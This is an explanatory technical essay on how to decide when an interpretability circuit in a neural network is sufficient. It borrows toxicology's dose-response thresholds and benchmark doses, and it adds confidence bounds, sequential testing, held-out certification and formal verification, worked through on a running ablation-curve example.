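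However, these checks may not be enough, because an ablation can change the final output a great deal without affecting a measurement made earlier in the model. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score that Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13. If the ablation experiments scored that layer too, ablating later layers could not have changed the result, because information in a transformer flows forwards. This would explain why ablating every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, gave exactly 0.704. It might also explain why random heads mattered more than the top-ranked ones, since the attention that best matched known regulation was in late layers.

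A positive control would help settle this. The researcher would ablate something known to affect the score and check that the score falls. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, and says that no suitable standard exists for gene regulation on this scale.

The experiment also does not test sufficiency, because it removed the supposedly most important heads and kept at least 274 others. An ablation curve is made by removing the least important heads first.

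### The no-effect concentration

One response to the problems with the NOEC was to estimate the threshold itself. The no-effect concentration, or NEC, is the point at which a fitted curve starts to bend. A simple version of the model is

response(x) = a if x ≤ γ
response(x) = a × e^(−b(x − γ)) if x > γ

where x is the concentration, a is the response of the control group, b is the rate of decline and γ is the NEC. *A Bayesian Facelift for Ecotoxicology* describes how to estimate the NEC as a parameter of such a model. Unlike a NOEC, it can fall between tested concentrations and has an interval of its own.

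The names NEC and NOEC can be confusing because they differ by one letter. The NEC is a claim that concentrations below γ do nothing to the organism, whereas the NOEC depends on the experiment. Crump had noted that if a substance has no threshold, the true no-effect level is zero.

For circuits, a real threshold would mean that beyond a certain size, the remaining heads contribute nothing to the task. The running example gives little reason to believe in one, because accuracy is still rising between 60 and 90 heads. A model in which accuracy rises in a straight line and then becomes flat can still be fitted, but the best breakpoint is at about 22 heads if the line is straight in k and about 50 if it is straight in the logarithm of k. Because the breakpoint depends so much on an arbitrary choice of scale, the data don't show a clear threshold. Neither version fits as well as the smooth curve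 that put the 90% cutoff at 26 heads.

### The no-significant-effect concentration

Fisher and Fox (2023), in *Introducing the no significant effect concentration (nsec)*, accept that the NEC is suitable only for data with a threshold. For smooth curves they propose the no-significant-effect concentration, or NSEC. The researcher fits a curve, finds the lower confidence bound for the control group's response, and reports the concentration at which the curve falls to that bound. *Methods for estimating no-effect toxicity concentrations in ecotoxicology* (2024) compares the two measures and combines them by model averaging, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether there is a threshold.

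Adapting this to the running example takes two steps:

1. Find the one-sided 95% lower bound for the full model's accuracy of 0.960. By the Wilson method, this is 0.930 with 200 prompts and 0.947 with 800.
2. Find where the fitted curve crosses it. With the four-parameter curve, this is at about 57 heads with 200 prompts and 94 with 800.

The NSEC uses the whole curve and isn't restricted to tested sizes, which fixes one of the problems Crump identified. It doesn't fix the most serious one, because more data still move the bound closer to the full model's accuracy and so make the circuit larger.

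The result also depends on how the researcher calculates the bound. The usual formula with 1.645 standard errors gives a bound of 0.937 for 200 prompts, which raises the size from 57 heads to 67 because the curve is nearly flat there.

### The benchmark dose

Crump's solution was to choose the size of effect first and then estimate the dose that causes it. The chosen effect is the benchmark response, and the dose at which a fitted curve reaches it is the benchmark dose, or BMD. The lower confidence limit on this dose is the BMDL. Crump used "benchmark dose" for the lower limit, but current guidance distinguishes them and normally uses the BMDL to set safety limits.

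For yes-or-no outcomes, toxicologists usually define the effect as extra risk. If P(d) is the proportion of animals harmed at dose d,

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

Dividing by 1 − P(0) means counting only the animals that would have been healthy without the substance. To apply this to circuits, count a wrong answer as harm. Then 1 − P(0) is the full model's accuracy, and the formula becomes

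extra risk = 1 − (circuit's accuracy / full model's accuracy)

An extra risk of 10%, the usual benchmark in toxicology, is therefore equivalent to a cutoff at 90% of full accuracy. On the curve fitted earlier, the BMD for this cutoff is 118 heads ablated, or 26 kept. With 200 prompts, the BMDL is 114 heads ablated, so the upper limit on circuit size is 30 heads. With 800 prompts, the upper limit falls to 28.

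Here more data make the reported circuit smaller, as Crump wanted, because the limit tightens toward the estimate of 26 instead of toward the full model. This depends on the curve having the right shape, and the four-parameter curve fits badly with 800 prompts. But the size of effect is explicit, so a reader who finds 10% too lenient can ask for another value.

Crump argued that the choice of curve would matter little as long as the benchmark response was large enough to measure directly. In the running example, an extra risk of 10% meets this condition because the tested circuit sizes lie on both sides of the point where the curve reaches it. An extra risk of 1% doesn't meet it, because the fitted curve would put it at about 113 heads, between the largest tested circuit and the full model, where the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed ceiling.

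| Rule | Circuit size, 200 prompts | Circuit size, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested circuit with no detectable loss | 60 | 90 |
| No-significant-effect size | 57 | 94 |
| Benchmark estimate, 10% extra risk | 26 | 26 |
| Upper limit from the BMDL, 10% extra risk | 30 | 28 |

### A confidence limit as the headline number

Murrell and colleagues (1998), in *Characterizing Dose-Response I*, criticised the benchmark dose for keeping some of the faults it was meant to remove. A benchmark dose reported as a confidence limit still depends on the number of animals and the doses tested, so two laboratories studying the same substance can report different values only because one used more animals. Murrell and colleagues preferred to report the point estimate.

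A limit depends on both the potency of the substance and the quality of the experiment. Comparing the upper limits on circuit size in two papers could therefore be misleading if one paper used 200 prompts and the other used 10,000. But a limit suits a claim that a circuit of some size is enough, because weaker evidence leads to a weaker claim. Reporting the estimate and the limit together solves most of this comparison problem.

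Murrell and colleagues also objected to how Crump scaled continuous effects. Crump divided the change by the control group's average, so a 10% increase in liver weight and a 10% increase in an enzyme counted as equal even if the enzyme can rise tenfold and the liver can't. They proposed dividing by the full range of the response instead:

scaled effect = (change from the control level) / (largest possible change)

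For an ablation curve, the largest possible change is the difference between the full and fully ablated models, so the scaled effect equals 1 − F. Normalised faithfulness therefore closely resembles a proposal that toxicologists were debating in 1998. A scaled effect of 10% is a stricter limit than an extra risk of 10%, which corresponds to 21% of the range between the full model and guessing. The stricter limit, F = 0.90, requires an accuracy of 0.914, which the fitted curve reaches at about 43 heads instead of 26.

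### What regulators recommend

EFSA first recommended the benchmark dose in 2005, for substances that damage DNA and cause cancer. It extended the recommendation to other substances in 2009, with default benchmark responses of 10% for yes-or-no data and 5% for continuous data. *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) made model averaging EFSA's preferred method for calculating the benchmark dose's confidence interval.

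In 2022, More and colleagues replaced this with Bayesian model averaging. The analyst gives each candidate curve a prior probability, usually the same for all, and gives its parameters prior distributions. The analyst updates both with the data, then combines the curves' distributions for the benchmark dose, giving more weight to the curves that the data support. The BMDL comes from the lower end of the combined distribution. This method lets assessors include results from earlier studies and needs less computing than bootstrapping.

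All of their candidate curves only rise or only fall, so the Bayesian method would handle a real dip in an ablation curve no better than the older method. Prior information would probably also help little, because there is no large body of comparable ablation curves to draw on.

The 2022 guidance kept the 10% default for yes-or-no data but dropped the 5% default for continuous data. It tells assessors to use an established value for the effect if there is one, or to have experts decide how large a change matters biologically. If nobody can justify a value, More and colleagues advise against using that effect to set a safety limit. Circuit researchers could apply the same rule to cutoffs that have no stated reason.

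The EPA also prefers the benchmark dose to the NOAEL, but its approach differs from EFSA's. In its 2012 guidance, the EPA selects a single well-fitting curve instead of averaging, suggests 10% extra risk as a standard for yes-or-no data, and defines the effect in standard deviations for continuous data. The two agencies can therefore get different results from the same data.

The UK committee, COT, was more cautious. In its 2026 report, it recommended that benchmark doses complement NOAELs rather than replace them. Members worried that assessors might use complicated software without understanding it, and that different programs could give different answers. They also worried that assessors could bias results by selecting only the data sets that are easy to model and ignoring messier but more informative ones. Circuit researchers could introduce the same bias by fitting curves only for tasks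 where accuracy rises smoothly.

COT defends keeping the NOAEL partly on the grounds that toxicologists know its weaknesses and have built their procedures around them. Their safety factor of 100 allows for an undetected effect of 10%. Circuit research has no such safety factor. Applying the same one to the running example would reduce the 114 ablated heads to one.

### The dispute over banning no-effect levels

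Ecotoxicologists have argued about no-effect levels more fiercely than food regulators have. In *Well past time to stop using NOELs and LOELs*, Landis and Chapman (2011) argued that the basic model of their field is the whole exposure-response curve, which no-effect levels do not describe. They called on two leading journals to ban significance tests for reporting exposure-response data. Landis (2017) listed what a NOEC leaves out, including the size of the response, the slope, the uncertainty and usually the power of the test.

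In *Response to Landis and Chapman (2011)*, Fox agreed with the criticism but opposed a ban. He thought better statistical education would achieve more than forcing everyone to use one method, and pointed out that an earlier ban by a medical journal had caused an uproar and a retreat.

The main defender of the NOEC has been Green, a statistician at the chemical company DuPont. In *Regression or significance tests*, an exchange that also includes Newman and Krull (2016), he describes a review of more than 100 fish studies. Curve fitting gave good estimates for 75% to 90% of them. For the rest, either no curve would fit or the interval covered every tested concentration, and Green argues that a NOEC was still useful there. He also warns that software will estimate a 10% effect from any fitted curve, even if the control group varies so much that the estimate is meaningless.

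Fox and Landis (2016), in *Do Not Be Fooled*, replied by reanalysing one of Green's examples, a study of the weight of oat plants treated with a chemical. Green had reported a NOEC of 0.103 grams per hectare from Williams's test. Using data read off his graph, they could reproduce this value only with a significance level of 0.56 instead of 0.05. At 0.05, Williams's test gave no NOEC, while Dunnett's test gave 13.13, more than 100 times Green's value. Removing one odd observation made the Dunnett result disappear too. They concluded that the data contain no real relationship between dose and response, and that the NOEC had only hidden this.

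Their example is more convincing than their general claim that a suitable model can always be found. Green's estimate of the 10% effect concentration from the same data was 0.39, with an interval from 0.007 to 22.8. An interval that wide is useless for setting a limit, but it lets readers see how uncertain the estimate is, which they can't tell from a NOEC of 0.103.

In *Relative robustness of NOEC and ECx against large uncertainties in data*, Tanaka, Nakamura and Yokomizo (2018) simulated experiments with a known true curve and checked how often the NOEC and estimates of the 5% and 10% effect concentrations were safe. When the data contained little noise, the NOEC did as well as the other estimates or slightly better. This is reasonable because a precise experiment can detect small effects, which lowers its NOEC. The equivalent for circuits is a no-effect size estimated from thousands of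 prompts, which would be safe, but a circuit of that size might include nearly the whole model.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The biggest difference from toxicology is that circuit researchers search for which heads to keep, so the measured loss at a given circuit size depends on the search as well as on the model. A toxicologist who gives a rat 10 mg of a substance doesn't select the molecules that will do the least harm. Dose-response methods therefore don't correct for a search, and the circuit researcher still needs to run the final test on prompts that weren't used in the search.

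Finding a safe dose is also evidence that all lower doses are safe, because less of a poison is normally less harmful. The corresponding claim for circuits is that adding heads to a sufficient circuit leaves it sufficient. This can be false because some heads make the correct answer less likely.

Running more prompts also costs much less than testing more animals. The 10% default became standard largely because it is near the smallest effect that an ordinary animal study can detect. This reasoning is open to question even in toxicology. In the exchange with Green, a government scientist pointed out that it may be circular to criticise NOECs for hiding large effects and then use the effects at NOECs to choose the benchmark. Circuit researchers have even less reason to adopt 10%. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error of an accuracy of 0.96 is 0.002, so they can usually measure a much smaller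 loss and should decide how much loss matters on grounds other than detectability.

The no-effect level is also less suitable for circuits than it was for chemicals. In toxicology, the cost of animals keeps experiments small enough that some dose shows no statistically significant effect. Prompts take little compute, so a circuit researcher can get almost any no-effect size by choosing how many to run.

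Finally, the same prompt can go through both the circuit and the full model, while an animal can't be in both the treated and control groups. This allows a paired comparison, which can change the result without new data. With 200 prompts, the 60-head circuit has six fewer correct answers than the full model. If it lost six and gained none, the chance that all six changes would be losses is 1 in 64, or 0.016, if losses and gains are equally likely. The loss is then significant, and the no-effect size rises from 60 heads to 90. If the circuit lost 14 and gained 8, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the no-effect size would stay at 60 heads.

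Toxicology's method for handling litters does carry over with little change. Animals from the same litter tend to respond alike, just as prompts from the same template do. More and colleagues include the correlation within litters as an extra parameter when fitting the dose-response curve. A researcher can fit an ablation curve the same way, treating each template as a litter, but results for different circuit sizes tested on the same prompts are also correlated, and that correlation would still need separate treatment.

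## Lower confidence bounds and held-out certification

With a no-effect level, a circuit passes when the experiment fails to detect a loss, so a small experiment makes passing easier. Requiring the data to rule out a loss larger than the tolerance fixes this, because a small experiment can rule out very little and so makes passing harder. The upper limit on circuit size from the BMDL already works this way, but it relies on a fitted curve. We can instead judge each circuit by a confidence bound on its own score.

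### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson bounds

The simplest rule is to compare the cutoff with a lower confidence bound instead of the measured accuracy. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound is the lower limit of the Wilson interval, calculated with z = 1.645 instead of 1.96.

The Clopper–Pearson bound comes directly from the binomial distribution. For x correct answers out of n, it is the accuracy L at which a score of x or higher would have a probability of exactly 5%:

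P(x or more correct out of n, if the true accuracy is L) = 0.05

If the circuit answers every prompt correctly, this reduces to L = 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.985 for 200 prompts.

For independent prompts, the 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound exceeds the true accuracy in at most 5% of experiments. The Wilson bound meets this limit only approximately. With 200 prompts, a circuit whose true accuracy is exactly at the cutoff of 0.864 (90% of the full model's accuracy) would pass 5.1% of the time under Wilson and 3.1% under Clopper–Pearson. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* prefers Wilson because Clopper–Pearson intervals are wider than necessary. Most software gives two-sided intervals, and the lower end of a 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound.

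| Heads kept | Measured accuracy | Wilson bound, 200 prompts | Wilson bound, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.849 |
| 30 | 0.855 | 0.809 | 0.833 |
| 40 | 0.890 | 0.848 | 0.870 |
| 60 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| 90 | 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.936 |

With 200 prompts, the 40-head circuit fails the cutoff of 0.864, and the smallest circuit that passes has 60 heads. With 800 prompts, the 40-head circuit also passes. Clopper–Pearson bounds lead to the same decisions. With 200 prompts, they are 0.847 for 40 heads and 0.893 for 60. More data therefore shrinks the certified circuit from 60 heads to 40, whereas it raised the no-effect size from 60 to 90.

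With 200 prompts, a circuit now needs 181 correct answers to pass, up from 173 when judged on measured accuracy. A circuit with a true accuracy of 0.85 now has a 1.5% chance of passing, down from 32%.

These bounds assume independent prompts. If the prompts come from 10 templates and results from the same template have a correlation of 0.05, 200 prompts are equivalent to about 103 independent ones, and 800 to about 162. After this adjustment, the 60-head circuit still passes with 200 prompts, where its lower bound is 0.877. The 40-head circuit fails even with 800 prompts, where its lower bound is 0.843, so certifying it for a wider task would require more templates.

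### Comparing the circuit with the model on the same prompts

The cutoff of 0.864 is 90% of the full model's measured accuracy, so the table treats that accuracy as exact. A paired comparison avoids this by estimating the loss directly. The researcher runs the circuit and the full model on the same prompts and counts b, the prompts that only the full model gets right, and c, the prompts that only the circuit gets right. The loss is

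d = (b − c) / n

and its one-sided 95% upper bound is

U = d + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The circuit passes if U is no larger than the tolerance. This is a non-inferiority test, the kind used in drug trials to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a set margin.

Suppose that at 60 heads, the full model answers 10 of the 200 prompts correctly that the circuit gets wrong, and the circuit answers 4 correctly that the full model gets wrong. The loss is 0.03 and its upper bound is 0.061, so the circuit does not meet a tolerance of 0.05. If the counts are instead 40 and 16 out of 800 prompts, the loss is still 0.03, but the upper bound falls to 0.045 and the circuit meets the tolerance.

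The bound depends on both the net loss and how often the circuit and the model disagree. If the 60-head circuit lost 6 of the 200 prompts and gained none, the formula would give a bound of 0.0498, just inside the tolerance. But the formula is unreliable with so few disagreements. A safer calculation uses the fact that the true loss cannot exceed the proportion of prompts that only the full model gets right. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on that proportion is 0.058 for 6 out of 200, so the circuit fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that both the usual formula and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow in simulated paired comparisons with small samples, and it recommends a Bayesian method that models the pairing.

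A similar calculation works for a cutoff at 90% of full accuracy. Each prompt's score is 1 if the circuit is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus 0.9 if the full model is right. The circuit passes if the lower bound on the average score is above zero. In the 200 prompts, the full model alone is right on 10 and the 60-head circuit alone is right on 4. The circuit's average score is 0.066, with a lower bound of 0.036, so it passes this rule but fails the stricter 0.05 tolerance.

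### Tests against the full model and against random circuits

Shi and colleagues had already applied formal hypothesis tests to six known circuits in 2024. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs. The other four came from trained models and performed the IOI, induction, Python documentation and "greater-than" tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase like "from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

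Shi and colleagues' equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. The null hypothesis is that the true frequency is within 0.1 of one half, and a circuit passes if the test does not reject it. As with a no-effect level, a circuit can pass because there are too few data to detect a difference. With 20 prompts, a circuit that scored higher than the model on only 5 would pass, with a p-value of 0.13. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

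This weakness didn't inflate the results for the circuits from trained models, because all four failed, beating the full model on between 3% and 24% of inputs. For a pass to count as evidence, the null hypothesis should be that the frequency lies outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. With 200 prompts, a circuit would then have to beat the full model on between 92 and 108 of them to pass. Even this version would be a poor test of sufficiency, since a circuit that did slightly worse than the full model on every prompt would fail even if all its answers were correct.

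The null hypothesis of their sufficiency test is that the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits of a chosen size, so the researcher has to show otherwise. With 100 random circuits, the candidate has to beat at least 96. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. That comparison is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit missing a tenth of the edges probably lacks something essential. Beating random circuits shows that the choice of components matters, but the circuit may still perform much worse than the full model. *MechRL* (2026) uses the comparison for this narrower purpose, replacing a circuit with a random subgraph of the same size to check that its particular edges matter.

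### Choosing a circuit and then testing it

The 5% error rate applies to a circuit chosen without looking at the test data. Reporting the smallest size whose bound passes has a milder form of the problem with reporting the first passing size. If five circuits had true accuracies just below the cutoff, and each was tested on its own set of prompts, the chance that at least one would pass is about 23%.

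#### Fresh prompts

If the researcher calculates only one bound, using test prompts kept separate from ranking and selection, the bound needs no correction for multiple comparisons, even if the search tried thousands of circuits.

The drawback is that the researcher gets only one attempt. If the chosen circuit fails, trying another size on the same prompts brings the problem back. A circuit with some margin is therefore a safer choice. If the accuracies in the running example are the true ones, the 20-head circuit would pass on 800 fresh prompts only 11% of the time, while the 60-head circuit would almost always pass.

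Testing on fresh prompts removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for a search that used the wrong score. In one comparison under zero ablation, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* looked at pairs of circuits in which the one with worse held-out performance had the better faithfulness score. Choosing by faithfulness in those pairs lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. A bound on the chosen circuit's accuracy would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the search had already found a better circuit.

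#### Correction for multiple tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. The running example has eight circuits between the empty circuit and the full model, so each gets an error rate of 0.05/8 = 0.00625, which corresponds to z = 2.50. The 60-head circuit still passes with 200 prompts, with a bound of 0.871. The 40-head circuit now fails with 800 prompts, with a bound of 0.859. Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict, tests the strongest result at 0.05/8, the next at 0.05/7 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The 40-head circuit fails under this correction too.

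#### A fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a better method for ablation curves. It was developed to choose settings for trained models with a guaranteed limit on errors, such as the confidence threshold above which an image classifier assigns a label. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the error rate exceeds the tolerance, so rejecting it certifies the setting. Researchers who know in advance which settings are most likely to be safe can test them in that order, each at the full 5% level, as long as they stop at the first failure.

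The natural order for testing circuits is from largest to smallest. With 800 prompts, the circuits with 90, 60 and 40 heads pass and the one with 30 fails, so the procedure certifies 40 heads. With 200 prompts, the 40-head circuit fails, so the procedure certifies 60.

| Rule, with a cutoff of 0.864 | Circuit size, 200 prompts | Circuit size, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First passing size | 20 | 20 |
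| Smallest size with a passing bound, uncorrected | 60 | 40 |
| Bonferroni correction for eight sizes | 60 | 60 |
| Fixed order, large to small | 60 | 40 |

This needs no correction because the researcher can certify an inadequate circuit only if the first inadequate one in the order wrongly passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proves the result the same way. The argument holds even if all the circuits share the same prompts, and it doesn't require accuracy to rise with size.

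A curve that dips can still make the procedure miss a good circuit. If the drop at 30 heads in the running example is real, testing will nearly always stop there, before reaching the adequate 20-head circuit, however many prompts the researcher uses. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points if the researcher divides the error rate among them. A researcher who starts at both 90 and 20 heads, for instance, would test from each at the 2.5% level. The testing order and the starting points must not depend on the test data.

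The guarantee holds simultaneously for all the circuits that pass. A researcher can therefore choose among them by another criterion, such as the logit difference, without new prompts. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) extends the approach to several limits. Its null hypothesis is that a setting breaks at least one of them. For a circuit, the limits could be separate tolerances for each template.

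### Adding prompts until the circuit passes

If the 40-head circuit fails with 200 prompts, the researcher may want to add more prompts and check again. With an ordinary bound, each extra check gives an inadequate circuit another chance to pass. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once, so the researcher can check after each prompt and stop at any point.

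The simpler version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each score lies between 0 and 1. After n prompts, the interval extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²n²)

The values of δₙ for all n add up to 0.05, so the chance of an error at one or more looks is at most 5%. This guarantee makes the interval wide, about 0.070 on either side after 2,000 prompts.

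In the other version, an imaginary gambler bets on whether each score will be above or below a candidate value for the true average. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the initial stake. The researcher therefore rules out every candidate value for which the gambler reaches that amount. This method gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little.

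Asiaee tested five IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. With 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals extended about 0.005 either side of the average. The 13-head circuit recovered an average of 0.972 of the normal logit difference. With the betting method, 357 prompts were enough to certify a recovery of at least 0.95, while 2,000 were not enough with the Hoeffding method. The three-head circuit took 840 prompts to reach the same level.

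Asiaee pasted the three heads' normal activations into runs on altered prompts instead of ablating everything else. A late head's normal activations already include the effects of the earlier heads that feed it, so these results do not show that three heads can do the task alone.

Another of Asiaee's experiments shows how much a certified score can depend on the test. It compared an image classifier with a compressed version that kept 256 of the 512 hidden units in one layer, while some units took their values from a different image. The two models agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

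### ApproxBrain: a certified circuit in a simulated fly

The fullest use so far of held-out certification for sufficient circuits is *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), a neuroscience study of simulations built from maps of the fly nervous system. Its results may not apply to real flies.

The main test used a walking simulator with 4,604 neurons. Other researchers had published a reduced circuit of 148 neurons that still produced the walking rhythm. Of these, 144 are motor neurons and one receives the stimulus. The experiment always kept those 145, so the circuit amounts to a choice of three interneurons from the remaining 4,459 neurons.

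Mahdavi and colleagues switched off everything outside the circuit and measured how far the rhythm score of the motor neurons fell below the intact simulation's. They repeated this for 32 random draws of the simulator's parameters, none of which they had used in the search. To pass, a circuit had to meet two conditions:

- An upper confidence bound on its mean loss had to be at most 0.05.
- An upper confidence bound on its failure rate had to be at most 0.2, where a failure is a draw in which the rhythm score falls below a fixed level.

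They used the bootstrap for the first bound, Clopper–Pearson for the second, and Holm's correction for the number of tests.

| Neurons kept | Mean loss | Worst draw | Failures in 32 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit (148) | 0.017 | 0.332 | 0 |
| Without any one of the three interneurons (147) | 0.912 | 1.000 | 32 |
| With a fourth interneuron added (149) | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 221 neurons, including the three | 0.015–0.024 | – | 0 |
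| 221 neurons, without the three | 0.912 | 1.000 | 32 |

The published circuit passed. Removing any one of the three interneurons did as much damage as removing all three, and so did replacing one with its same-type partner on the other side of the body. This is strong evidence that the choice of neurons matters, though Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test every possible set of three.

The mean hides one bad draw, which lost 0.332, more than 60% of the total loss over all 32 draws. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly warn that average faithfulness can mask failures on individual inputs in language models. A circuit with a certified mean may still fail a rule that limits the loss on every draw. The circuit had passed without the fourth interneuron, but adding it removed the bad case.

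That single draw also makes the bootstrap bound questionable. Just over a third of bootstrap samples leave it out, and 32 draws are too few to show reliably how often such cases occur. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its one-sided bound for a fixed sample size adds √(ln(20)/(2 × 32)) = 0.216 to the mean, so even a circuit with no measured loss would fail the 0.05 tolerance. A circuit with a mean loss of 0.017 would need about 1,360 draws to pass. Mahdavi and colleagues state that their certificates are not a distribution-free guarantee.

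The bound on the failure rate is more secure. Mahdavi and colleagues report an upper bound of 0.091 for no failures in 32 draws. The Clopper–Pearson formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/32) = 0.089, so their figure is slightly too high, but both values are below the limit of 0.2. A Bonferroni correction for 32 tests would raise the bound to 0.183, which is still below the limit.

A circuit's mean loss can be within the tolerance even when its upper confidence bound is above it. In a larger experiment, which simulated a male fly's whole central nervous system of 176,422 neurons, the search found a circuit of 88,435 neurons with a mean loss of 0.082, within the tolerance of 0.10. But the upper bound from 30 held-out draws was 0.102, so the circuit wasn't certified at that tolerance. A circuit of 113,578 neurons had an upper bound of 0.011 and passed easily.

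Mahdavi and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the protected neurons perform alone. In one simulation of the nerve cord, the input and motor neurons reproduced 95% of the normal response with everything else removed, so any circuit that included them would have looked sufficient. In an ablation curve, the score of the empty circuit provides the same baseline.

### Certificates of stability and formal guarantees

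The word "certified" can refer to properties other than accuracy. *Certified Circuits* (February 2026) certifies that the choice of components is stable under edits to the discovery data. By default, for image classifiers, it deletes each example with 60% probability, runs circuit discovery on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if a lower confidence bound on its selection probability is above 95%.

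The certified number of edits is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(q), rounded down

where τ is the required probability of selection and q is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and q = 0.6, r is 1. The certificate therefore covers adding, removing or replacing one example, with 99.9% confidence. Larger data sets allow more, up to 59 edits in the experiments. Replacing all the discovery data with a fresh sample would usually exceed this limit.

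The certificate does not cover accuracy, since a discovery method that always returned the same useless components would be perfectly stable. On ImageNet photographs, however, the certified circuits peaked at 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, well above the peak for ordinary circuits about twice the size. These are point estimates, so a sufficiency claim based on them would still need a lower confidence bound on held-out data.

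Formal verification gives a guarantee with no sampling error. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins a circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input. A verification program then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a tolerance for any input in a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph. A variant proves the same for a continuous range of ablation values, which addresses the sensitivity of results to the choice of ablation value.

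In experiments on four small vision models, circuits that had only passed on sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance over the whole region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. Verified circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger. For one image classifier, the verified circuits averaged 19.2 filters instead of 16.5, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a quarter of a second.

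These proofs apply to small regions around chosen images. They rule out rare failures that sampling would miss inside a region, but provide no evidence about a new photograph outside it. Existing verification programs also cannot handle large language models. A held-out confidence bound is better suited to sufficiency claims about language tasks, where the next prompt is a different sentence rather than a slight alteration of an earlier one.

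The same work also proves that, under certain conditions on the two regions, adding components to a verified circuit never makes it fail. Sampled accuracy can fall when components are added, as the drop at 30 heads in the running example may show.

### Larger circuits, more prompts and a tolerance

Certification usually gives a larger circuit. With 200 prompts and a cutoff at 90% of full accuracy, the first passing size was 20 heads and the fitted curve crossed the cutoff at 26, but the smallest certified circuit had 60. Some of this difference comes from having too few prompts. If the 40-head circuit's true accuracy is 0.890, it has a 29% chance of being certified with 200 prompts and a 70% chance with 800. Failing to certify a circuit is therefore weak evidence that it is inadequate.

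The number of prompts needed depends mainly on how far the circuit's accuracy is above the cutoff. The 40-head circuit would need about 1,400 prompts to have a 90% chance of passing. The 20-head circuit, with a true accuracy of 0.870, would need about 27,500 for the same chance. Running that many is feasible with template-generated prompts and a small model, but hand-written tasks rarely have so many.

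A bound also applies only to the ablation rule and prompt population tested. The 26-head IOI circuit, for example, scores very differently under mean ablation and resampling, and testing more prompts would not remove the difference.

The researcher still has to choose the tolerance. In the paired comparison with 800 prompts, the 60-head circuit's upper bound of 0.045 meets a tolerance of 0.05 but not one of 0.04. If the 90-head circuit loses 20 of those prompts and gains 12, its upper bound is 0.022, so tightening the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the certified size from 60 heads to 90.

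## How much loss to tolerate, and summaries that avoid the choice

Running more prompts cannot determine whether the tolerance for the 60-head circuit should be 0.05 or 0.04. Even if millions of prompts made the accuracies in the running example practically exact, with losses of 0.07 at 40 heads, 0.03 at 60 and 0.01 at 90, someone would still have to decide which loss is small enough. A cutoff, a benchmark response and a non-inferiority margin are all ways of specifying that choice.

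### Possible grounds for a tolerance

The best basis for choosing how much loss to tolerate is the circuit's intended use. A researcher who wants to run the circuit in place of the model can count the extra errors. In the running example, the full model makes 40 errors in 1,000 prompts, the 60-head circuit makes 70 and the 40-head circuit makes 110.

Someone who plans to study every head by hand can instead choose g, the smallest gain in accuracy that would justify studying one more head. The best size is then the number of heads, k, that maximizes accuracy − g × k. If the measured accuracies are correct, this is 20 heads for g between 0.0015 and 0.014, 60 heads between 0.0007 and 0.0015, and 90 heads between 0.0002 and 0.0007. Forty heads is never the best choice, because going from 20 to 40 heads adds only half as much accuracy as going from 40 to 60. The choice of g is still a judgement,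 but it is easier to argue about than a bare 90% cutoff.

Whether an average is good enough also depends on the use. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the tolerance as the largest allowed absolute drop in accuracy, and says that a circuit within the tolerance on a task is also within it on any subset of the task's prompts. This is false for average accuracy, because an average loss of 0.05 could consist of a loss of 0.50 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. Similarly, one bad draw caused most of the loss in ApproxBrain's published circuit.

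Basing the tolerance on the full model's own variation sounds more objective. If rewording the prompts shifts the model's accuracy by two points, a circuit that loses one point seems good enough. The researcher first has to subtract sampling error from the variation, as with repeated discovery runs, because otherwise smaller test sets would lead to a looser tolerance.

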